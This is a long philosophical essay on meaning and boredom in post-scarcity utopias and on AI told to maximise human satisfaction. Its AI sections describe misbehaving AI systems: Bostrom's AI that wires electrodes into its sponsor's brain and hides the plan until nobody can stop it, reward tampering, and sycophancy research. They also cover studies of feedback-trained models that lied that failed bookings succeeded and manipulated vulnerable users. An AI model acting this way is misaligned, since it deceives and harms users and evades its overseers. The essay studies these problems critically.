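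Lederman agrees that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself for the person who does it, and that a world without it would have lost something. But he denies that such a world would be worse overall, because most jobs are not like Fleming's, and friendship, family and art could more than make up for the loss. He also finds it narcissistic to lament the end of disease because it deprives somebody of the chance to be a hero. This objection applies to preferring the nurse's life to the utopian's, since the nurse's service depends on other people being ill.

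He still expects to grieve, and compares this to the loss of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, once the staple food there. Young people no longer speak them, and some buy their chestnuts in shops. The old people are sorry, but they don't want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. The comparison shows how someone can be right both to mourn a way of life and to let it go. But it depends on the new life being better, and that is easier to believe of a valley that got enough to eat than of people who already have enough and are losing their purpose.

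He also fears that he would stop feeling part of a common effort with leading scientists and artists, and games would not relieve this fear. He doesn't understand everything they do, but he understands enough to feel included. He would lose that feeling if machines became as hard for people to follow as people are for cockroaches. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more hopeful. Gregory Conti fears that AI will destroy the chances for achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation, and the paper replies that AI may also inspire ambitious people to do greater things. That is plausible while human ambition can still add something to science. Once it can't, mathematicians could still work to understand proofs that machines had found. Lederman thinks some understanding is good in itself, even for someone who isn't the first to reach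 it, though he admits that this doesn't console him much, since he trained to produce knowledge rather than just acquire it.

### Elina Makropulos and the tedium of immortality

Even a good supply of games and proofs might run out if people lived long enough, as they probably could in a society that had solved its medical problems. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument for this in a 1973 paper on a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that has kept her 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, and everything that could happen to a woman like her has already happened. She refuses another dose and dies.

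Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive, like those Epicurus recommended. Others, which he called categorical, give her a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a novel or see a child grow up. His dilemma about endless life concerns the second kind:

1. If a person's character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or exhaust her categorical desires, and she will be bored.
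2. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, the later person may care about nothing that she cares about now, so she has no clear reason to want that future.
3. So an endless life is either intolerable or not something she has reason to want for herself.

A post-instrumental world would make the first possibility more likely. Other people's needs keep giving a nurse or a farmer reasons to go on, because there are always more patients and people have to be fed again next year. Someone who relies on her own projects for those reasons has to keep thinking of new ones.

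The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked pleasures that people can repeat. People want some pleasures only once. If a man who is afraid of heights climbs a mountain to prove that he can, he has no reason to prove it again. But people go on enjoying good food, sex, music and prayer, as long as they don't have too much of any one at a time. They could still enjoy most of these if there were no useful work left to do.

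To illustrate Fischer's point about spacing, suppose each pleasure takes five years to become fresh again and a woman wants one every day. She needs 5 × 365 = 1,825 different pleasures, however long she lives. But this assumes that each pleasure recovers completely. If it is 1 per cent weaker each time, it will have lost almost two thirds of its strength after a hundred repetitions, or five hundred years, and its total value can never exceed a hundred times its initial value. Fischer's point would then hold for a very long life but not for an endless one.

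The second step of Williams's dilemma is also weaker than it looks. A ten-year-old who loves dinosaurs will grow into a woman who rarely thinks about them, but few people would say the girl had no reason to want to grow up. People change gradually, and each change can make sense to the person going through it. If Elina's interests had changed this way over three centuries, she might at every stage have had good reason to stay alive, although the young Elina would have found the old one's interests baffling.

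Fischer's reply deals best with the boredom that comes from having too much of something. Yorke draws on a classification by Martin Doehlemann that distinguishes this from existential boredom, in which nothing seems to matter. Eating the same dish less often cures the first kind, but it may do nothing for someone who has plenty of pleasures and cannot see why any of them is worth pursuing.

### Curing boredom with technology

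A society that could edit brains could easily remove the feeling of boredom, as it could remove grief. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes this feeling from whether a life is interesting. Someone who watched the same drop of water run down a window every day and was fascinated every time would not be bored, but her life would still be monotonous.

Whether a pill that removed boredom would solve the problem depends partly on what boredom does. It usually moves people on to a better activity, so the pill could keep someone in a useless job, just as a drug for motivation could keep a student on the wrong course. But the pill could also restore a man's enjoyment of Bach's cello suites after he has heard them five hundred times and grown bored. That would be good for him, because the music is as good as ever and his boredom reflects only the state of his nervous system.

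Elina's case is harder because she has nothing better to move on to. Her boredom is as useless to her as chronic pain, and it would be cruel to refuse her the drug on principle. The drug would relieve her, but it would give her something to live for only if it also restored her interest in particular people and things. A drug that did this might change her character, and then Williams would ask whether the cheerful woman who took up watercolours had any connection to what Elina wanted. This worry seems weaker if the drug revives her old interests, but it would be serious if the clinic picked new ones because they were easy to satisfy.

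Like soma, a cure for boredom could make people put up with a badly run society. If the games were poor and nobody had friends, it would be better to fix those problems first.

### What only one person can do

Some activities would keep their point even in deep utopia, because part of what people want is for a particular person to do them. Suppose a man has let down an old friend and sends a machine to apologise for him. Even if it finds better words than he could and delivers them perfectly, his friend still hasn't had an apology from him. The same is true if he promised to sit with her in hospital and sends a more entertaining companion, or if he has a machine remember his mother on the anniversary of her death.

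Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* argues that relationships could fill much of the space that work leaves, and takes eighteenth-century aristocrats as a precedent. They did not work for pay or look to work for meaning, and they advanced through their connections at court. The example shows that people can occupy themselves almost entirely with one another. It is not altogether encouraging, because courtiers competed for royal favour, which would stay scarce even in a world of abundance, though friendship need not involve that kind of competition.

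Lederman adds that people have to form their own characters, including their tastes, sense of humour and way of being patient or angry. He also thinks people will have to weigh philosophical arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines find all the new arguments. A machine could help with both. It could even make someone patient by editing her brain, so her own part is less the labour than the choice of what to be like. If the machine made that choice as well, it would have designed her character for her.

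Games against other people also pass this test. A woman who wants to beat her brother at chess can't have a computer do it for her. She can't delegate understanding a theorem either, although brain editing might spare her the years of study. The cancer researcher's work fails the test because her patients wanted to get well and had no reason to mind who cured them. Her work was valuable because it helped them, and it would have helped them just as much if someone else had done it, so a machine could replace her.

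Technology could still make any of the surviving activities pointless, because they depend on other people continuing to care who does them. A man might spend a month learning a song for his sister's birthday and still play it badly, when she could have asked a machine for a better performance at any time. His effort has a point only as long as she would rather hear him than the machine.

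## Telling an AI to make everyone satisfied

An AI told to satisfy the man's sister could change her so that she no longer preferred his birthday song to a machine's. It might make her like its own playing best, or remove her interest in songs altogether. An AI told to satisfy everyone could do the same with any want that is hard to meet or that abundance can't meet.

### Smiles, electrodes and a thermometer

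Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn that idea into a function the machine can maximise. He thinks justice, freedom or self-development would raise similar problems. Danaher discusses some of Bostrom's examples in an essay for IEET. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI can do so efficiently by paralysing their faces. If the programmer forbids direct interference with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If she asks for happiness instead, it can put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Bostrom calls such failures "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that the AI does what people asked, but in a destructive way they did not foresee.

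Testing might not reveal the problem in time. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, so the sponsor grows more pleased as the AI improves. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in his brain would make him happier. He would not complain afterwards, because he would be delighted. Bostrom adds that the AI might hide the plan until nobody could stop it.

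In a simpler case, a landlord pays a caretaker according to a thermometer reading. The caretaker can raise the reading by heating the building or by holding a lighter under the thermometer. Similarly, an AI can meet any measured goal by changing the measurement, provided it can influence something other than the goal that affects the measurement. The landlord can lock the thermometer in a box, but he couldn't protect a measure of satisfaction this way, because the AI is supposed to improve the lives of the same people whose satisfaction measures its success.

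The AI then chooses its method by cost. Suppose a city's AI has £1 million to raise people's answers to a survey question about how satisfied they are. Raising one person's answer by a point costs £5,000 through better housing and care, or £50 through a drug that lowers expectations. The AI can gain 200 points with housing and care or 20,000 with the drug. Protecting the survey forms from tampering would not change this, since the people who took the drug would be answering honestly.

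Bostrom's AI could understand that its sponsor didn't want this and still act on the goal it has, rather than the one he meant to give it. An intelligent machine would presumably understand that much, as today's language models can already explain why a person who asks for happiness isn't asking for electrodes. Developers now mostly shape an AI's behaviour through examples and ratings rather than by writing down a single goal, so a great deal depends on what gets rated highly.

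### Leaving one thing out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* that an AI would need a detailed and reliable description of what people value, because some omissions would ruin the result. He imagines minds that lack just one human value. A mind without boredom replays its best experience until the end of time. A mind that wants to feel love and discovery, but doesn't care whether the feelings are about anything real, becomes its own experience machine. A third mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't quite know whether this last mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

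Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds, however clever, would not get tired of repetition. Exploring would be useful to them only as a way of finding something good, so once further searching was unlikely to be worthwhile, they would stop and repeat the best thing they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

The harm from leaving a good out of what an AI measures depends on how that good combines with the others. Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week, and each hour with friends produces one unit of friendship and each hour of films one unit of entertainment. An AI that measures only entertainment gives her ten hours of films. If the two goods add up, this is as good for her as an even split, since 10 + 0 = 5 + 5. But if films mean little to her without friends to discuss them with, it may be more accurate to multiply. An even split is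 then worth 5 × 5 = 25, and the AI's choice is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires some goods to work like this. Consciousness very probably does, because nobody can enjoy anything without it, but novelty is more doubtful. The argument won't persuade hedonists, who think pleasure is the only good and would deny that the first two minds have lost anything that matters. It should worry anyone who is unsure about hedonism, because an AI that acted on it could remove the desires that might lead people to reconsider it, and, as Yudkowsky points out, nobody would then want those desires back.

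### The musician's four futures

The same difficulty arises when a fairly well-meaning AI tries to satisfy one person rather than a whole civilisation. A musician has too little time to play and no decent instrument. The AI can leave her alone, give her time and instruments, alter her so that she wants only silence, or teach her to love unfamiliar music. The invented scores below measure how good each result is by her current values and by the values she would have afterwards.

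| What the AI does | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Gives her time and instruments | 8 | 8 |
| Makes her want only silence | 1 | 10 |
| Teaches her to love unfamiliar music | 5 | 9 |

The AI gives her time and instruments if it goes by her present values. If it goes by her later values, it makes her want silence, because silence is easy to supply and will satisfy her completely. Under the second rule, it doesn't matter that she would have been horrified by the change.

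A third rule permits an action only if it beats doing nothing by both sets of values. It rules out the silence treatment, which scores 1 by her present values, while doing nothing scores 4. It permits both the instruments and the lessons but can't choose between them, because the instruments score higher by her present values and the lessons by her later ones. Adding the scores in each row would favor the instruments, 16 to 14. But if the AI could make her love silence enough to score 20, silence would total 21 and win. Adding also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of her. The third rule doesn't need that assumption, because it only compares scores within each column.

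The third rule is attractive, but it forbids curing an addict who doesn't want to be cured. Suppose that by his present values, doing nothing scores 6 and treatment scores 2. By the values he would have after recovering, doing nothing scores 1 and treatment scores 9. The rule still forbids treatment, however grateful he would be later, because treatment scores lower than doing nothing by his present values.

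Sometimes that is the right answer. Most people think a competent adult may refuse treatment, and letting an AI override him because he would later be grateful would also let it interfere in many other ways. But the rule would give the same answer if he were about to die of an overdose or if the drug had destroyed his judgement. It also leaves unclear which of his attitudes count. An addict may crave the drug and also wish he could stop, so whether treatment passes depends on which of the two the AI counts.

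The rule can also stop an AI from undoing existing damage. Once the musician wants only silence, restoring her love of music will look bad by her present values, so the rule forbids it. The rule also depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. In a society where machines supply all the food, an AI that did nothing might leave her to starve, which would score 0 by anybody's values. The silence treatment would then pass, because it scores 1 and 10 while starving scores 0 and 0. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare the treatment with a decent life that she was entitled to anyway.

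### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formulate this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a standard model of decision-making, in which an AI in state *s* takes an action *a* and moves to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the AI tries to maximize the total. The reward function is usually fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as *s*, so the same step can have a different value before and after she changes, and someone has to decide which θ to use when evaluating it.

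In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. By his original values, showing them is worth −100 each time and doing nothing is worth 10. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, showing them is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100. If the AI judges each step by the values Bob has at that moment, showing him the theories for three steps is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so it converts him. By his original values, the same three steps are worth −300.

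They compare eight objectives that an AI might have:

| Whose values judge the result | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Those the person starts with | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values further |
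| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Can favour quick rewards with bad effects later |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

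Going by a person's starting values can lead to misery, though it sounds safe because it seems to give the AI no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this by adapting a case of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he becomes a poet and hates it.

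The last objective in the table is a stricter version of the musician's third rule. It requires an action to be acceptable under every set of values the AI could produce, including some that it never will. If the AI could make the musician want only silence, that possible version of her would get a veto and might well reject the gift of a cello. The AI's power to harm her would then become a reason not to help her. The simpler rule avoids this by considering only the values she has now and those the chosen action would give her.

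Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either allow influence that seems wrong or are too cautious to be practical. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They tested particular objectives on small examples and chose the numbers themselves, so their results don't prove that no such solution exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to treat someone whose values are changing.

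Making an AI more short-sighted is not a reliable fix either. A short-sighted AI may not convert Bob, because doing so increases its reward only from the third step. But it will give people clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

The most important example is probably Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she will be glad of it and want more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people who would object to converting Bob would think the trainer did Diana a favour. A rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike, so it can't be right about both. The scores leave out the differences that matter, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that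 exercise leaves Diana able to think for herself.

### What happens when users give the marks

Chatbots already provide evidence about training an AI on people's approval. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it on sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Many then train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Carroll and colleagues compare this last stage to judging by the values a person ends up with, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer may therefore earn a good rating by flattering people as well as by helping them.

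*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models protected a user's self-image more often than human advisers did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48 per cent of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user whichever position the user held. An earlier analysis of the AI company Anthropic's preference data found that agreeing with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

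Flattery also makes users worse at judging it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and thought themselves more intelligent and empathetic. They also trusted these models more and rated them as less biased, so a company that relied on such ratings would conclude that its product was improving.

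Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained directly for users' approval. In each round, they collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and used them to train a small model that already had safety training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the customer that the booking had succeeded, or to talk him out of the trip by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

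Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable, the model learned to pick them out by clues in their background and encourage their worst impulses, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. An average satisfaction score, or a test on typical users, could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

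Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the models' results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment shows that a few users who reward manipulation can be enough to teach it to a model, but not how often this happens in real training, because the users were simulated and the vulnerable ones were set up to reward bad advice.

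Companies have had to respond to milder cases. OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being. The paper attributes the flattery to training that rewards affirmation, which leads models to confuse supporting a person with endorsing whatever she believes.

That explanation may be incomplete. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On three tests of flattery, models trained on sample conversations but not yet on preferences already scored at least 92 per cent of what they scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues therefore think developers'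 choice of training data is more to blame than users' taste for flattery.

These were fairly small models, and later training sometimes mattered. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6 per cent after training on the sample conversations to 93.5 per cent in the final version, though most of the rise came after preference training had ended. The results don't contradict those of Williams and colleagues, who studied what happens when a developer pursues users' ratings much harder. Together, the findings suggest that dropping preference training wouldn't eliminate flattery, while training a model to maximise thumbs-up ratings could make it far worse.

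*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing flattery can also cause problems, because a model that resists users' influence may stop responding to their good reasons. If a user shows why a sum is wrong, the model should change its answer. Developers need the model to distinguish persuasion from pressure, and people need an AI that influences them to make the same distinction.

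### Asking what people would want on reflection

An AI might try to satisfy the desires people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky proposed this for humanity as a whole in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". It handles some of the hard cases well. If they were better informed, Bob would probably reject the conspiracy theories and Diana might welcome the nudge. The addict might choose treatment if he could think clearly about it.

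It would be hard to find out what these improved people would want. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers generally can't work out both what someone wants and what mistakes she is making from her behaviour alone. A chess player who loses may be bad at chess, or she may be letting her opponent win. Some philosophers' ideal judges would also have to know everything, so nobody could put a real person in their position and ask her. So the AI would have to estimate what people would want, and they might find it hard to object to an estimate of what they would think if they were wiser.

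Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, complains that philosophers bring in ideal desires to rescue the desire theory from every objection. He argues that a fully informed person could still change her mind or have irrational or repellent desires. One familiar solution he offers for changing desires is to count only what people still want when they get it. If a man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before, he should get easy listening.

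This is sensible advice for planning a party. But an AI that follows the same principle and can change the man's taste would judge each moment by the desires he has at that moment, which is how the AI came to convert Bob. Heathwood was explaining what makes a life go well, not what an AI should do. A theory of well-being could be right and still be dangerous for a powerful AI to maximise.

### Limiting how an AI may influence people

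Developers could instead restrict the AI's methods. It could be allowed to supply instruments, information and lessons, but never to drug people, edit their brains or deceive them. This would rule out the silence treatment no matter how highly the musician would rate it afterwards, and nobody would need to know what is best for her.

A list of forbidden methods is weak because a capable AI can look for one that isn't on it, as Bostrom's example of the smiling faces shows. A short list of permitted methods would be safer, but even ordinary conversation allows a lot of manipulation. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model got users to take harmful actions partly by leaving out the bad consequences, so a ban on false statements would not have been enough to prevent it.

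Forbidding all influence would go too far, because a tutor or therapist who never changes anyone is useless. It is also hard to know how a person's values would have developed without an AI that she talks to every day. It would probably be better to allow only changes that people can judge and refuse, which is also what separates teaching from conditioning. The musician could then take lessons, but the addict could also refuse treatment, so somebody would still have to decide when his refusal should count.

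### A list of goods, or rules that people agree on

If the AI aimed instead at an objective list of goods, such as health, friendship and achievement, it could no longer raise its score just by changing what people want. Making the musician want silence would take away her music and give her nothing in return. Treating the addict would count as an improvement.

The AI could still cheat on the measurements. If it counted friendship by the number of messages people exchanged, it could fill their days with trivial ones. An incomplete list would also have Yudkowsky's problem of the missing value. And if the list ignored what people want, the AI might force the musician to practise for eight hours a day for the sake of achievement. A hybrid theory, on which achievement benefits her only if she also enjoys it, would remove that reason to force her, but it would give the AI a reason to alter her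 until she enjoyed the practice.

Another approach is to give the AI standards to follow instead of a good to maximise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Professions already work somewhat like this. A doctor offers treatment, explains the risks, accepts most refusals and acts without consent in certain emergencies, rather than trying to maximise her patients' satisfaction. Those rules lead to a more sensible answer about the addict than any of the formulas do, because people have worked them out over many actual cases.

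Agreed norms are also vulnerable because an AI could influence what people agree to. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended from one person's changing values to a whole society's, and the same difficulty would then return. Huxley's citizens, for example, would happily agree to soma. Norms are also better for limiting what an AI may do to people than for setting a society's aims, and a rich society that followed all of them could still be dull. That is a reasonable risk to accept for the sake of safety if people remain free to find better aims themselves.

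### Keeping options open

If nobody is sure which values are right, an AI could at least avoid making changes that people can't undo. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to society as a whole. In his *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought began publishing in 2025, he argues that a civilisation could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of how good it might have been. He uses "viatopia" to mean a society that is well placed to reach a very good future but has not settled on a final ideal. Such a society would try not to lock in one group's values while people were still learning and arguing about them.

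This approach favours giving the musician her instruments, since she can put them down whenever she likes. It counts against the silence treatment and may favour treating the addict, whose addiction prevents him from doing most of what he otherwise could. So it can permit a cure that the third rule forbids, though it would need to limit the use of force to protect people who freely make narrow choices.

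Delay can also do harm. A long public debate about the ideal society does not help people who are in pain now, and curing their diseases commits nobody to a particular utopia. Some good things also require commitment. A couple who raise a child give up other lives they could have led, and a society that always preferred the reversible option would have to discourage them. The case for waiting is much stronger when a change would affect everyone's values at once, because there might be nobody left who could notice a mistake.

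An option also has to be one that people could still want to use. The silent musician, like the patient without desires, would have no reason to take an antidote. She would be more likely to reconsider if the AI had left her some curiosity about her old life, or if she still had friends who missed her playing.

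## Why these futures are unsettling, and what the unease shows

A visitor who found the musician sitting contentedly in silence would probably be disturbed, even though she could truthfully say she had everything she wanted. He might be noticing a loss that she no longer can, or only reacting to a life unlike his own. The same doubt applies to all seven cases in this table.

| Case | What it supplies | What it takes away | Who decides | Would the inhabitants approve? |
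|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Any experience a person could want | Real events and real people | The user, who may then forget having chosen | Yes, but they may not know where they are |
| Happiness pill | A lasting good mood | Sorrow and guilt, even when they fit | The user or, in Huxley's novel, the state | Yes, partly because of the pill |
| Removal of desire | Freedom from frustration | Attachments and reasons to act | The person, before the treatment | With no desires left, they would have no view |
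| Installed desires | Wants that are always met | Earlier aims and loyalties | The person, or whoever controls the treatment | Usually, because the treatment makes them |
| Universal leisure | An income and free time | The status, structure and bargaining power of a job | Governments and the owners of the machines | Probably, if they chose it or grew up with it |
| Post-instrumental world | Practical results without effort | Being needed | Perhaps nobody in particular | Probably, though some would be bored |
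| AI told to satisfy everyone | High satisfaction | Any want that is expensive to meet | The AI, pursuing a goal its developers gave it | Yes, whatever it had done to them |

The inhabitants approve of their future in nearly every row of the table, so their approval can't explain why people find electrodes in the brain so much worse than an endless holiday. Any explanation has to come from the other columns or from the people judging these futures.

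### Strange worlds and unreal ones

Readers may be attached to the life they know, which could explain some of the unease in every case and was part of the reason people refuse the experience machine. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future that went well would make us uncomfortable because it was better than the present. His *31 Laws of Fun* gives the example of Benjamin Franklin. Some things about our era would delight him and others would horrify him, partly because it has improved on his own.

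Readers of that essay objected that Franklin might be horrified by things that are in fact horrifying. For example, he might at first find nuclear weapons and same-sex marriage equally shocking, though he would be right about nuclear weapons and probably wrong about same-sex marriage.

People don't object to every large change, however. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky suggests imagining today's world without cancer, hunger or violence. Nobody has ever lived in such a world, but most people should see it as a major improvement. When he surveyed people about fictional utopias, they agreed much more readily on single features of a good society than on complete descriptions of one. Attachment to the familiar therefore doesn't fully explain the unease, because it doesn't account for why people would welcome a cure for cancer but not a cure for missing their son.

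Losing contact with reality is the best explanation of why the experience machine is unsettling. It also explains the unease about the AI that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain, and partly explains the unease about the woman whose pill keeps her cheerful at a funeral. But a patient without desires may still see the world accurately. Someone who accepts Heathwood's Brand-New Life lives in a real city with real friends, and a man who no longer needs a job is as much in touch with reality as he was before.

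### Mill's question to himself

A different complaint is that these futures leave people with nothing to strive for. The best-known support for it comes from John Stuart Mill's *Autobiography*. Mill read Bentham in the winter of 1821 and soon decided to be "a reformer of the world". He expected to be happy all his life, because he could always make progress toward this goal but never fully reach it.

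In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in low spirits, John Stuart Mill imagined that all his aims in life had been achieved and that every reform he hoped for could happen at that instant. He asked himself, "would this be a great joy and happiness to you?" and answered "No!" He had expected to find his happiness in pursuing these reforms, and if achieving them didn't attract him, he saw no reason to pursue them. He fell into a depression that lasted through the winter.

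Mill then asked whether the fault was in his own life or in life generally. He thought that if reformers succeeded and everyone were free and physically comfortable, pleasures that struggle and hardship had kept alive might stop being pleasures. This is very close to asking whether a post-scarcity society would be good. But he was a poor judge of it at the time, since almost nothing pleased him. Around the same time, he was tormented by the thought that composers would run out of tunes, because the octave has only so many notes.

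He also later changed his answer. In 1828 he read Wordsworth and found a pleasure in nature and feeling that had no connection with struggle, that everyone could share, and that social progress would enrich. He concluded that lasting sources of happiness would remain once the greater evils were gone. He also decided that people become happy by aiming at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake. A post-scarcity society would give people fewer chances to rescue one another but more time for art.

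### James at Chautauqua and Orwell on Christmas

In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), the American psychologist William James described his visit to something like a small utopia: Chautauqua, a summer assembly for adult education on a lake in New York State. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport, and no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed for a week, charmed by all of it. He was astonished to feel relieved when he left. He complained of "this atrocious harmlessness of all things" and wanted to return to a world with sins and dangers in it.

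This counts against blaming such reactions on unfamiliarity, because Chautauqua was about as familiar to James as a university town. He explained his reaction by saying that people need to see a struggle, and at Chautauqua the struggle was already over. Then, from a train near Buffalo, he saw a workman high on an iron structure. He realised that he had been looking at life as "a remote spectator", longing for heroism while labourers all around him showed it every day.

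James had corrected his view of where heroism was found, but he still thought life needed it. The man on the ironwork who inspired him, though, might well have preferred a railing to keep him safe. A life that is exciting to watch can be exhausting or dangerous to live, and some of the distaste for peaceful utopias may come from judging them as spectators rather than as people who would live in them.

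George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943) in the socialist weekly *Tribune*, argued that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. The poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell thought descriptions of permanent happiness always fail, from the Christian heaven to the novels of H. G. Wells. He believed Bruegel's painting of well-fed men asleep among the food shows how empty the idea of an endless good time is. He compared most inventors of utopias to someone with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

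Orwell was right that relief is a bad guide to what people will enjoy once the pain has gone. But his evidence came from books, and a contented thirty-year friendship can be good to have even if it is dull to read about. He suggested that the real aim of socialists was human brotherhood, and that happiness, as far as anyone knew, had always been a by-product. He didn't conclude that they should keep some misery for contrast.

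The newsletter The AI Philosopher makes a cruder version of the complaint. Bostrom remarks that children and healthy retired people already live well without jobs, and the newsletter replies that adults support the children and that the retired have earned their retirement. It argues that people who let machines provide for them would be freeloaders, and that only what people earn has value. Freeloading is usually wrong because somebody else has to do the work, but here nobody would have to. The claim about earning also seems false, because childhood friendships and fine afternoons have value though nobody earns them.

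Still, the lack of anything to strive for explains much of the unease about universal leisure, the post-instrumental world, constant bliss and the removal of desire. It doesn't explain unease about the experience machine, which could simulate an ascent of Everest with frostbite and several failed attempts, so anyone who would refuse a machine like that must be objecting to something else. Nor does the lack of striving explain unease about desires that somebody has installed, because these could be difficult to satisfy.

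### Yudkowsky's theory of fun

Yudkowsky tried to work out what a better world would need for people to want to live in it. He called the result fun theory, and *31 Laws of Fun* is his summary of it for novelists and people who think about the future. He begins by asking them to picture an ordinary day after people have got used to utopia. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but two months later he might not be enjoying himself much.

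Several of the laws concern effort. Yudkowsky would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, much as a good video game still has to be challenging. He thinks people should keep encountering new things and learning from them. They should do things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand, and their actions should have lasting consequences, because a series of excellent games doesn't add up to a life story. He also thinks designers should change people's surroundings before altering their minds, and should prefer small mental changes to large ones.

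Two of his other laws are a problem for the post-instrumental world. He says people shouldn't have to share a playing field with vastly superior minds, because most people dislike being overshadowed. He also says that offering a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses the offer. If he's right, a woman crossing the Alps on foot would enjoy it less knowing that a machine would collect her whenever she asked. But climbers today can often radio for a helicopter, and many still seem to find the challenge real.

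A society could keep superior machines out of chess tournaments with little harm, but people would die if it also kept them out of hospitals. Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out how to satisfy all his laws at once. The laws are also one writer's account of what makes a future attractive, and a hedonist could reply that someone in perpetual delight would not need most of them.

### The underground man's rebellion

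Yudkowsky also wants people to plan their own lives rather than be shaped by some greater power. The narrator of Dostoyevsky's *Notes from the Underground* (1864), a spiteful retired civil servant, makes the same demand much more angrily. He attacks the belief, popularised by the Russian radical Nikolai Chernyshevsky, that people who understood their true interests would act on them and that a rational society could then meet every need.

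He argues, roughly, that even if science could list everything in a person's interest and predict what he will choose, the list would leave out his desire to choose for himself, even foolishly. So if society gave him every comfort and left him nothing to do but sleep, eat cake and have children, he would do something destructive to prove that he was a man and not a piano key. If the scientists could predict that too, he would deliberately go mad.

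This is unconvincing as a forecast, since most comfortable people don't wreck their lives to make a point, and the man making it is unwell himself. He is more persuasive about value. A society could give people everything on a list of their interests and still wrong them by making all their decisions for them. Many objective-list theorists would add freedom of choice to the list, but then no planner could supply the whole list without leaving people some decisions of their own.

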